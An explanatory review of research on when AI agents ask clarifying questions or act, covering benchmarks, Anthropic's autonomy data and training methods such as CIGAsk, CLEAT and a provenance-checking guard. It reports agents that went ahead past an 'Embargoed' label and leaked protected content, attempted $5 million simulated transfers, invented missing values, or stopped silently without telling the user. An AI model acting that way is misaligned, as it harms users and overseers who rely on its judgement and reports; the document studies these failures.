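The lowest score, 28%, was on tasks where sources disagree. In one task, a user asks for a briefing based on a file that "should be" the approved 2024 draft, and wants the agent to confirm this in a registry of reports. The registry gives 2025. A similar conflict would arise if the shop owner gave one date for the sale and the supplier's contract gave another. The agent can't detect the conflict from the instruction alone and has to open the second document.

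Liu and colleagues examined 1,637 runs in which the sign of trouble could appear only in a tool's output. The agents held back correctly in 62.6% of them. In 74% of the failures, the sign had already appeared and the agent went on anyway. In another 23%, the agent never reached it. They conclude that the problem is mostly compliance, not awareness. That goes somewhat further than the evidence, because a model can have the sign in its context without taking account of what it means. In some runs, though, the model had plainly taken account of it. GPT-5.4 repeated a label reading "Confidential – Embargoed" and then produced the protected content.

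#### Tests built around wrong instructions

Wang and colleagues built the Noisy ToolBench benchmark from their collection of problem requests, about a sixth of which contained errors. Its main finding, however, is that when a request leaves out a value a tool needs, agents tend to invent one instead of asking. Wang and colleagues attribute this to training on next-token prediction, in which a model learns to continue a text plausibly.

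A mistaken instruction supplies every value the agent needs, but at least one is wrong. The agent can catch the error more easily when a tool rejects it. A login service rejects a mistyped password, so the agent learns that something is wrong. A mailing service will accept "Monday 14 June" even if 14 June is not a Monday. A test made up only of errors that tools reject would overstate how often an agent catches errors that tools accept.

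Liu and colleagues mention two newer tests that come closer to covering mistaken instructions. FixedBench (2026) gives coding agents reports of bugs that someone has already fixed, so the right response is to leave the code alone. Another 2026 test, by Han Luo, Bingbing Wen and Lucy Lu Wang, includes tasks that are impossible because the instruction rests on a false premise.

In all these tests, the agent has some way to discover the error, but many real mistakes leave no clue. If the owner had written "Monday 22 June", which is a Monday in 2026, the date would look fine to any agent that had no other record of the sale. A high score therefore wouldn't mean that an agent catches the same share of its users' mistakes.

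### Caution before consequential actions

Under the decision rule, an agent should ask more readily when a wrong guess would have lasting effects. AgentAbstain allows a rough check of whether models do this, because 131 of its pairs involve an action such as sending or deleting and 132 require only a report.

When the task was flawed, the models asked or refused about as often in cases that involved an action (63.0%) as in those that ended in a report (62.0%). Seven of the 17 models refused less often when an action was involved. This comparison doesn't account for how large or reversible each action was, but a model that weighed consequences should show a bigger difference.

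High stakes didn't reliably stop them either. DeepSeek V4 Pro got 6.7% of the high-stakes pairs right, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 53.3%. Three models tried to transfer $5 million in a simulated bank. One of them, GPT-OSS 120B, entered the recipient as "IRS Tax Department". The payments failed only because the account didn't hold enough money.

In 17.8% of the flawed runs, the agent avoided the harmful action but didn't explain why. Kimi K2.5 did this in 37.6% of its flawed runs. Liu and colleagues count a silent stop as a failure because it gives the user nothing to act on. A shop owner, for example, would find the sale email unsent, with no question to answer. With full credit for silent stops, the best model would have got 74.7% of the pairs right instead of just under 60%, so the scoring choice explains part of the poor results but far from all.

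### Which gaps lead agents to ask

Huang and colleagues' benchmark, AM-Bench, covers only incomplete instructions, but it offers evidence of what prompts an agent to ask. One of its 48 tasks replaced a request to count the lines in a file with a request for a suitable summary, which left the goal ambiguous. In a harder version, the user named the file but not the result they wanted.

Huang and colleagues ran five models in four harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that assembles its context and runs its tool calls. With three attempts at each version of each task, this came to 20,160 runs. A run succeeded only if the agent finished the task and respected every constraint in the original instruction.

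Nobody answered the agents' questions. To estimate what answers would have achieved, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task. If J is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, C is 1 if the agent asked and 0 if it didn't, and F is that average, then

estimated result = (1 − C)J + CF.

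| Instruction | Finished | Succeeded | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraint missing | 77.5% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Asking would have helped most when the goal was missing, raising success by an estimated 24.1 percentage points. The estimate changes only the runs in which the agent asked a question, so agents must have asked in at least 24.1% of the runs with a missing goal. When a constraint was missing, the estimated gain was only 3.2 points. That corresponds to questions in about 4% of runs, if the tasks where agents asked would have succeeded at the usual rate once the missing constraint was supplied.

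Agents thus seem to ask mostly when they can't continue. They don't know what to produce without a goal, but they can finish the job when a constraint is missing. Most mistaken instructions are like a missing constraint, because the agent can still act on them. For example, an agent given "Monday 14 June" has everything it needs to send the email. If this pattern holds for errors, agents will ask about them less often than they ask about missing goals.

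The zero in the last row of the table is less bad than it looks, because no one had told the agents about the restrictions they broke. A careful employee might have broken them too. The tasks with ambiguous constraints are a fairer test. In one scheduling task, the instruction prohibited clearly secret material but left the agent to work out whether that covered some of its tools. Across these tasks, agents finished 72.3% of the runs but succeeded in only 33.7%. Answers to their questions would have added just 3.1 points because they asked so rarely.

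### Research agents that answer a different question

Even an agent that only writes a report can waste hours of its user's time if it misunderstands the request. Wen and colleagues based their test of research agents on questions from real use. Three junior researchers used such an agent for two weeks and reworded any question that got an unsatisfactory answer. In 176 of 203 cases, the final wording contained information missing from the first, most often the scope of the question, such as a period, place or population.

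Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of detail from questions in three existing benchmarks, producing 1,922 altered questions. They gave these to three agents and had a model sort the replies. On a sample of 192, the model's labels agreed almost perfectly with the researchers' labels. The table shows the replies to questions with all their important details removed, with the range across the three benchmarks.

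| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | Didn't notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.2–1.0% | 12.6–51.0% | 48.0–87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | 12.6–18.1% | 7.6–32.6% | 54.7–74.3% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.5–2.0% | 6.0–18.0% | 80.0–92.8% |

GPT-5.4 asked much more often than the two smaller agents, which were trained specifically for research. But when a question was missing only its scope, it asked in less than 2% of cases. One such question was about using the drug tranexamic acid to control bleeding after a tonsillectomy, and the altered version left out the operation. DR Tulu's answer shifted to bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

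Fully altered questions lowered the agents' scores by 26% to 65%, depending on the agent and benchmark. The share of citations that supported their claims didn't change significantly, so a reader who checked the footnotes wouldn't have noticed that the agent had given a good answer to a somewhat different question.

Failing to notice a gap isn't always harmful. When the words "moderate-to-severe" were removed from another question about methotrexate, DR Tulu still covered severe cases and kept its perfect score, so it didn't need to ask about the missing detail.

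Stating an assumption didn't reliably help either. In three of the four kinds of altered question, answers with a stated assumption lost more quality than answers from agents that hadn't noticed the gap, probably because agents notice the worst gaps, where any guess is risky. The test also had no reader, so the scores leave out the main benefit of stating an assumption, which is that a reader who sees "I have assumed you mean lung bleeding" can correct it at once.

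### When Claude Code stops and when people interrupt it

Anthropic's 2026 study of agent autonomy used records of real use rather than tests. According to Anthropic's summary, which the investment professionals' society CFA UK reposted, when the work was at its most complex, Claude Code stopped to ask a clarifying question more than two times for every interruption by a person.

Darwin AI's *How Much Freedom Do We Give AI Agents*, a software vendor's account of the study, lists the commonest reasons on each side.

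| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information | 21% | It seemed stuck or slow | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |

Vague requests caused only about one in eight of the agent's stops. Choices between approaches caused far more, and many of those may have been matters of taste, where the user had made no mistake. There is no separate figure for instructions that looked wrong. In nearly a third of interruptions, the user supplied context that the agent lacked. Asking at the start might have prevented some of these interruptions, though an agent can't always tell that it is missing something.

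A low rate of interruption doesn't prove that the agent is doing well. The Decoder reports Anthropic's explanation that new users have little reason to interrupt because they approve each action as it comes up. As users gain experience, they let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong, though they still leave more than 90% of its steps alone. Experienced users use full automatic approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for new users.

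People also seem to check less closely when the work is harder. Among developers who use Anthropic's models in their own products, 87% of tool calls in simple tasks had some form of human oversight, compared with 67% in complex ones. This leaves the agent with more responsibility for stopping when a task is complex.

These records can't show how often an agent should have asked but didn't. In a test, the researcher knows the true goal and can count the missed questions. In real use, nobody records the user's true goal, so when an agent smoothly follows a mistaken instruction, the result looks like a success. Another limitation is that Anthropic was studying its own product.

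### The model or the software around it

In AM-Bench, the harness seemed to affect how often agents asked more than the model did. Huang and colleagues found that the rate of asking had a standard deviation of 7.4 percentage points across harnesses and 3.9 across models. Most of the spread across harnesses comes from one of them, NullClaw, where agents asked in 26.6% of the altered tasks. The averages for the other three were between 8.5% and 10.7%. A harness can therefore triple the rate of questions, but the result doesn't show that most harnesses differ much.

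Which harness looked best also depended on whether questions received credit. NullClaw was 2.3 points behind Codex, OpenAI's coding harness, on observed success, but 6.4 points ahead when its questions were credited. A test that treats a question as an unfinished task therefore favors agents that guess.

Liu and colleagues checked the effect by moving four models to a different harness. In OpenClaw, Opus 4.7 held back on 92.2% of flawed tasks, up from 79.0% in Anthropic's software, but went ahead on only 69.5% of sound ones, down from 76.1%. It also ran on a different cloud service, which may have contributed to these changes. GPT-5.5 hardly changed. Kimi K2.5 was moved from OpenClaw to OpenAI's software. Unlike Opus, it went ahead on more sound tasks after the move, 81.3% instead of 64.2%. It also held back slightly more often on flawed ones.

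Models behave differently even in the same harness. In OpenClaw, the six openly available models held back on 43.0% to 62.1% of flawed tasks, compared with 92.2% for Opus. A developer can't predict the result from the model or the harness alone. In AM-Bench, switching from OpenClaw to NullClaw raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's average success by 8.6 points and lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1.

A model update can also shift the balance. DeepSeek V4 Pro told flawed tasks from sound ones about as well as its predecessor, V3.2, but it was quicker to act. Liu and colleagues suggest that training that rewards action could cause this. Developers who change the model or the harness should therefore rerun the test with both sound and flawed instructions.

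### Users who always answer

AgentAbstain and AM-Bench end when the agent asks a question. Other tests let a simulated user reply. *AppWorld-UL* (2026), which tests agents in a set of simulated apps, reviewed 312 replies from its simulated user and found only four incorrect, or 1.3%. That accuracy makes the test dependable, but few real users are as accurate, and none always reply instantly.

In terms of the decision rule, such a test sets the cost of a question to zero and the chance of an uncorrected error close to zero, which can reverse the right choice. With the earlier figures, asking the owner about a draft was worth nothing. If questions were free and the owner left only 1.3% of errors uncorrected, asking would be worth about $22. An agent could then improve its score by asking questions that a real owner would find a nuisance.

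An agent can still fail after asking, even if the user replies perfectly. *AppWorld-UL* describes agents that ask so vaguely that the user can't help, and agents that follow the reply but break a requirement from the original instruction. Others ask several questions at once and match the answers to the wrong questions, which is a reason to number them. AM-Bench's estimates assume that an agent uses every answer as well as if it had been in the original instruction, so the real gains from asking would probably be smaller.

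Most simulated users also speak only when the agent asks, whereas real users may interrupt on their own. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), people interrupted an agent when it clicked the wrong thing, got stuck in a loop, or ignored a requirement such as a $100 limit for shoes. A test without such interruptions exaggerates the harm from asking too little when someone is watching, but it is realistic for an agent that works unattended overnight.

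Some people notice or say less than a simulated user would. The study of persona evolution includes users who see an agent's error but don't correct it, and users who confirm only one of several items in an order. Agents may take that partial answer as approval of the whole order. Agents also accept a user's imprecise description of a device without checking it with the diagnostic tool, so a mistaken description can affect the agent's work.

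A shop owner could cause similar trouble by approving the email's subject line without mentioning the date, or by replying "As I said, the 14th." To cover these cases, a test could have some simulated owners answer hours later, repeat the wrong date or never reply, and could deduct points for each question the agent asks.

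## Training models to choose between asking and acting

Developers can try to get an agent to ask at the right moments by adding a line to its prompt, such as "If the request is unclear, ask before acting." Researchers found that such prompts often changed how much a model asked without making it better at choosing when to ask. Several groups have therefore tried training the model to make this choice or adding a separate check.

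### Why telling a model to ask isn't enough

Li and colleagues tried several prompts on Qwen2.5-7B, a small openly available model, using questions about financial tables. About 16% of the questions were ambiguous. One prompt made the model ask something before every answer, and its answers were worse than when it never asked. Another prompt let the model decide whether to ask, and it did so for about 33% of the ambiguous questions and 41% of the clear ones.

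The model's questions were also too vague. In one case the user wanted to know "the operating loss carryforward amount", and the table gave figures for both 2018 and 2019. The model asked, "Could you provide more context?" The simulated user repeated the request, and the model gave a wrong figure. Asking "Which period are you asking about?" would have resolved the ambiguity.

Larger models have similar trouble. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) gave five models shopping and household tasks, half of them with details removed. The same prompt told every model to seek clarification if the goal was ambiguous or lacked key details. On the household tasks, DeepSeek V3.2 asked for clarification on roughly 90% of the incomplete requests and GLM-4.7 on roughly 4.5%. On the shopping tasks, GPT-5.1's published rates imply that it asked for clarification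 on 4 of 47 incomplete requests and 13 of 47 complete ones.

The shopping result may partly reflect how the test was designed. Matsnev made requests incomplete by deleting words such as "black" or "leather", and the shortened request can look like a normal one from someone who doesn't mind the color or material.

### How CIGAsk scores a question

Li and colleagues' own method, CIGAsk (September 2026), uses reinforcement learning. The model attempts each task several times, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. CIGAsk scores each clarifying question in four steps:

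1. The model asks its question, and a simulated user who knows what the request meant replies. GPT-4o plays the user.
2. A frozen copy of the model, which training doesn't change, estimates the probability of the correct answer given the conversation so far.
3. The same copy repeats the estimate with the user's reply removed.
4. The difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities is the question's information gain.

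As a formula,

information gain = ln P(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − ln P(correct answer | conversation without it).

The researchers limit the result to between −0.5 and 2, then multiply it by 0.3 to get the reward. The table shows three cases with invented probabilities. In each, the frozen copy gives the correct figure a 20% chance without the reply.

| Model's question | User's reply | Chance of the correct figure with the reply | Information gain | Reward |
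|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Which period are you asking about?" | The right year | 80% | 1.39 | 0.42 |
| "Could you provide more context?" | The same request again | 22% | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| "Which period are you asking about?" | The wrong year, by mistake | 5% | −1.39, limited to −0.5 | −0.15 |

The last row shows a weakness, since the model asked a good question but lost points because of the user's mistake. When Li and colleagues had a much smaller model play the user, it replied correctly in only one of the eight cases they checked. The model trained with this simulated user asked for clarification on 46% of ambiguous questions instead of 87%.

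The frozen copy keeps the scoring consistent, because the scores would shift during training if the model scored its own questions. When Li and colleagues had the model do its own scoring, the share of ambiguous questions it asked about fell to 23%.

### A separate reward for when to ask

A reward for information gain applies only when the model asks a question, so it can't penalize the model for not asking. CIGAsk therefore adds a second reward at the end of each attempt, based on a training-data label that marks the request as ambiguous or clear.

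| Request | Model asks | Model answers without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

Let q be the model's estimate of the chance that a request is ambiguous. Asking has an expected reward of 0.3q − 0.3(1 − q), and answering at once has −0.3q, so asking is better when q is above one third. The threshold would be one half if the table gave 0.3 instead of zero for not asking about a clear request, so the zero makes the model more willing to ask. The model also gets up to one point for a correct final answer, which lowers the threshold below one third when a reply would help.

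Li and colleagues removed each reward in turn to see what it contributed. The answer score, from 0 to 1, measures word overlap with the correct answer.

| Version | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only, model decides | 32.9% | 41.0% | 0.481 |
| CIGAsk | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |
| CIGAsk without the signed reward | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |
| CIGAsk without information gain | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 |
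| CIGAsk without either | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.683 |

The signed reward accounts for most of the questions the model asks. Information gain mainly makes those questions more useful. Among requests the model asked about, information gain raised the answer score from 0.700 to 0.768.

If 160 of every 1,000 requests were ambiguous, even the full version would ask about 140 of them and about 218 of the clear ones. The same reward can produce far fewer needless questions. When Li and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B the same way, it asked about 81.3% of ambiguous requests and only 3.1% of clear ones. They ran each version once, so some of these differences may be chance.

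### How CLEAT learns the value of a question

A question can reveal something about the user without helping the agent decide what to do. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; a different group from the one behind AM-Bench) gives the example of an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline. Asking which airline the user prefers doesn't help the agent choose, but asking when the user has to arrive does.

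CLEAT, published in October 2026, scores a question by how much better the whole task goes if the agent asks it:

1. The researchers stop a simulated task at a point where the agent could ask something.
2. They run the rest of the task twice with the agent carrying on in its own way.
3. From the same point, with the same hidden user goal, they run it twice after a promising question and once after another.
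4. They subtract the average score for carrying on from the average score after each question.

The result is

value of a question = average score after asking − average score after proceeding.

Suppose the two runs without a question score 0.4 and 0.6, and the two runs after the question about arrival time score 0.7 and 0.9. The averages are 0.5 and 0.8, so the question is worth 0.3. If the run after the airline question scores 0.5, that question is worth 0.

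A single comparison like this is very noisy. If every run had an even chance of success, the difference between two averages of two runs each would have a standard deviation of 0.5. CLEAT therefore trains a small network, the controller, on many such comparisons to predict a question's value from the conversation. After training, the controller picks the question with the highest predicted value, and the agent asks it if that value is above zero.

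The agent trains on the same runs, so the right answers for the controller keep changing. Asking becomes more useful as the agent learns to use replies well, and less useful as it learns to manage alone. When Huang and colleagues stopped updating the controller during training, average scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 percentage points in the six settings they tried.

With Qwen3-4B, another small model, CLEAT had a higher average than 13 other methods in all ten test settings. On travel planning it scored 63.7%, compared with 50.5% for the next best method and 26.7% for the untrained model. Some of its other leads were small, such as 24.9% against 24.2% on telecom support, a difference well within the variation between runs.

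In one setting, the requests contain false premises, which makes them similar to mistaken instructions. For example, a user asks whether "awful huge" or "huge awful" is the correct order and wrongly states that adjectives are ordered by word length. The agent trained with CLEAT questioned the rule and then answered correctly. Agents trained with two other methods also asked something, but they didn't question the rule and answered incorrectly. Across this setting, CLEAT's agent resolved every false premise in 51.5% of tasks, up from 41.0% before training.

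### Two ways to measure good asking

Huang and colleagues also report results on IN3, a set of vague and fully specified instructions. CLEAT's agent asked before answering on 85.6% of the vague instructions. Its judgement accuracy, the share of all instructions on which it correctly asked about a vague one or went ahead with a fully specified one, was 83.95%.

If s is the share of instructions that are vague, r the rate of asking about them, and f the rate of asking about clear ones, then

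judgement accuracy = s × r + (1 − s)(1 − f).

The first figure is r alone, so an agent can raise it by asking about every instruction. The table compares CLEAT's agent with two hypothetical ones, assuming half the instructions are vague.

| Agent | Asks about vague instructions | Asks about clear instructions | Judgement accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEAT | 85.6% | about 18% | 83.95% |
| Asks very readily | 95% | 60% | 67.5% |
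| Always asks | 100% | 100% | 50% |

The 18% comes from the formula and depends on the share of instructions that were vague. If that share were anywhere from 20% to 80%, CLEAT's agent would have asked needlessly about roughly 16% to 23% of the clear instructions. The share also affects how impressive the accuracy is, since an agent that always asked would score 80% on a set where 80% of instructions were vague.

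Huang and colleagues also tested whether the questions got useful answers, which neither figure measures. The agent recovered 67.6% of the missing information, with important details given more weight.

### Separating two kinds of doubt

An agent can be unsure what the user wants or unsure whether its next step will work. Usually only the first is a reason to ask the user. In the sale email, the agent is confident it can send the message but doubts the date, so it should ask. If the date is clear but the mailing service keeps returning errors, the agent should try something else.

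A single confidence score mixes the two. Matsnev therefore had agents report two numbers at every step, using only a longer prompt:

- Request uncertainty runs from 0, when the goal has exactly one reading, through 0.5, when the user probably has a preference they didn't state, to 1, when critical details are missing.
- Action confidence, also from 0 to 1, is the agent's estimate that its chosen action will help to complete the task.

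The agent gives the first number before it chooses an action. If the number is 0.5 or higher, it must ask.

Matsnev evaluated the choices with F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if the agent asks about most incomplete requests and few complete ones. Splitting the score raised the five models' average F1 from 0.39 to 0.68 on household tasks and from 0.18 to 0.46 on shopping tasks. GLM-4.7 improved on both kinds of task. GPT-5.1 improved on the household tasks but still asked about only 10.5% of the incomplete shopping requests.

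How often a model asks depends on where the developer sets the threshold. When Matsnev raised it from 0.5 to 0.75, the share of incomplete household requests that GPT-5.1 asked about fell from 48.4% to 3.7%. Reporting a second confidence score also seems to distract agents from their work. Average task success fell from 28.6% with one score to 27.0% with two, and GPT-5.1's success rate fell much further on some demanding tasks.

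All the models were overconfident about their actions, so a developer should correct their confidence scores before using them in a formula that weighs asking against acting. A developer can still use the uncorrected scores to rank steps from safer to riskier.

### Asking for the information it brings

An agent can also value a question by how much it expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty. Information theory measures this uncertainty as entropy, the sum of −p ln p over the possible goals, where p is each goal's probability. The question's expected information gain is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the reply. If the agent sees a 70% chance that the user means Monday 15 June and a 30% chance that they mean Sunday 14 June, the entropy is 0.61, and a reliable answer would reduce it to zero.

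Computing this for every possible goal and reply is impractical in open conversation. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) instead trained a small model, the clarifier, to estimate when a question would be informative. The clarifier works beside an agent, reading the result of each tool call and then either asking the user a question or staying silent.

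In training, the researchers know the user's true goal, written as a text of L tokens. The reward is

(1/L) × [ln P(goal | conversation, question, reply) − ln P(goal | conversation)].

If the goal is 20 tokens long and the reply raises its log probability by 4, the reward is 0.2, and the full goal has become about 55 times as probable. The reward for staying silent is zero, and the reward for a needless question can be negative because the extra text can lower the true goal's probability. The clarifier therefore learns to ask when the expected gain is positive. In use, it doesn't have the true goal, so it can't calculate the gain and compare it with a cutoff.

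Deng and colleagues tested the clarifier with five agents on simulated retail and airline support. Average success rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, while the clarifier asked 1.2 questions and added 0.3 steps per task. An untrained clarifier more than four times the size asked 2.6 questions per task and slightly lowered success, to 23.0%. The smaller clarifier was trained only on retail tasks but helped more with airline tasks, though the airline test had just 50 tasks.

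Better questions could help these agents only a limited amount. One of them succeeded on 15.4% of tasks with vague instructions and 18% with the user's full intentions written out, so most of its failures had some cause other than an unclear request.

Information gain can also favor questions that don't matter, such as which font to use in the sale email. If the owner is equally likely to want any of ten fonts, asking which one has an expected gain of 2.30, nearly four times that of asking about the date. Huang and colleagues found signs of this problem when they chose questions for training using an estimate of information gain instead of CLEAT's predicted value. Success on airline tasks was 23.3%, compared with 35.0% for CLEAT and 26.7% with no guidance. They suggest that informative questions may have used up turns the agent needed for the work. Information gain still beat no guidance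 in four of the six settings they tried.

### Checking where an action came from

A separate check can also make an agent stop, however it was trained. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) introduces ProvenanceGuard, which checks before each tool call runs that the tool suits the request, that every value has a source in the conversation or earlier results, and that the agent hasn't chosen among several possible interpretations without grounds. If a check fails, the software can block the call and ask the user.

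On one set of recorded runs, ProvenanceGuard let through 2.1% of the runs that strayed from the user's intent, while a model simply asked to judge the runs let through 44.3%. On another set, the figures were 18.7% and 32.4%. ProvenanceGuard also interrupted fewer successful runs, 13.0% compared with 31.2%.

Mistaken instructions are a hard case for this approach. If the agent puts "Monday 14 June" in the sale email, the check on values would pass it because the date comes from the owner's request. If the agent silently changes it to "Monday 15 June", the new date may have no source, so the check could flag it. The check would therefore be better at stopping silent correction than silent compliance.

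### What the methods leave out

The table shows which parts of the full decision affect the choice in each method.

| Method | Size of the loss | Reversibility | Cost of asking or waiting | Proceeding with a note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIGAsk | No | No | Fixed penalty for asking about a clear request | No |
| CLEAT | Only if the task score includes it | Only if the task score includes it | Optional price per question, zero by default | Only if the task score rewards it |
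| Matsnev's two scores | No | No | No | No |
| Deng and colleagues' clarifier | No | No | No | No |

A reward that ignores the size of a loss and whether it can be reversed gives a model no reason to treat a draft differently from a mailing. CIGAsk's reward favors asking above roughly the same level of doubt in both cases, one third or somewhat less. With the earlier figures, a $20 question was worth asking before sending the email if the chance of an error was above 1.75%, but it was never worth asking about the draft. A model trained on CIGAsk's reward alone would therefore ask too little before the mailing and too much about the draft.

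ProvenanceGuard has a similar gap, since it only classifies an action as aligned or misaligned. Deng and colleagues' clarifier also has a timing problem, because it intervenes after a tool call, which is too late if that call sent the email.

A reward that covers only asking and answering can also train a model to leave out its assumptions. CIGAsk prompts the model to give only the value, and the answer score falls with every extra word. Suppose the model guesses that an ambiguous request refers to 2019 instead of asking, and is right. The answer "73,260" scores 1, while "73,260 assuming you mean 2019" has one correct word out of five and scores 0.33. Both lose 0.3 because the model didn't ask. The total reward is therefore about 0.03 for the flagged guess and 0.7 for the silent one, although the flagged guess is more useful to the reader.

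If annotators mark a request as ambiguous only when a detail is missing, they will mark "Monday 14 June" as clear because it contains a date. Training would then deduct 0.3 whenever the model questioned it. A developer could prevent this by labeling contradictory requests as ones the model should ask about.

These are predictions from the rewards, and none of the papers tested them with mailings or payments. CLEAT does allow other responses, because its score depends on how the task turns out. In one example, the model was told to write a script to calculate an average from a data file, but not which column to use. The untrained model's script always used the first column. After training, the model wrote a script that let the user choose a column by name, which made the question unnecessary. Huang and colleagues picked this example by hand, so it shows only that such behavior can emerge.

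### Putting a price on questions and notes

Some methods already penalize questions. SGP, a 2025 method by Berant and colleagues, uses an adjustable penalty coefficient to steer how readily a model asks. Li and colleagues compare it with CIGAsk, which deducts 0.03 per turn on one set of conversations. CLEAT subtracts a penalty for each question from the task score if the test specifies one. Without a penalty, the agent will take up the user's time with a question whenever it predicts any gain, however small.

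CLEAT's formula could cover the full decision if its scores measured losses. For the sale email with the attentive owner, we can assume each question costs $20.

| Case | Score after asking | Score after proceeding with a note | Value of the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent email | −$50 | −$372 | +$322 |
| Draft | −$50 | −$30 | −$20 |

An agent trained on such scores would learn to ask before the mailing but proceed with a note on the draft. To produce these scores, the simulation would need an owner who reads some notes and misses others, a record of what a correction can fix, and a penalty for waiting. If the simulated owner read every note, the agent would learn to rely on notes that busy people never open.

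None of the methods here gives a model explicit credit for stating an assumption. Training could add this credit by scoring the result after the user has had a chance to respond to the note. A flat bonus for every stated assumption would be easier to set up, but the model could earn it by listing trivial ones, which would make the doubtful date harder for the user to find.

Rare disasters would still be hard to learn from. CLEAT's training plan allows for at most 120 rounds of 16 situations with five runs each, or 9,600 runs. Even if every run carried a 1-in-1,000 risk of a ruinous loss, the agent would experience only about ten such losses. The method also has to run the same task several times from the same starting point, which is possible in a simulation but not with a real mailing to 4,000 customers.
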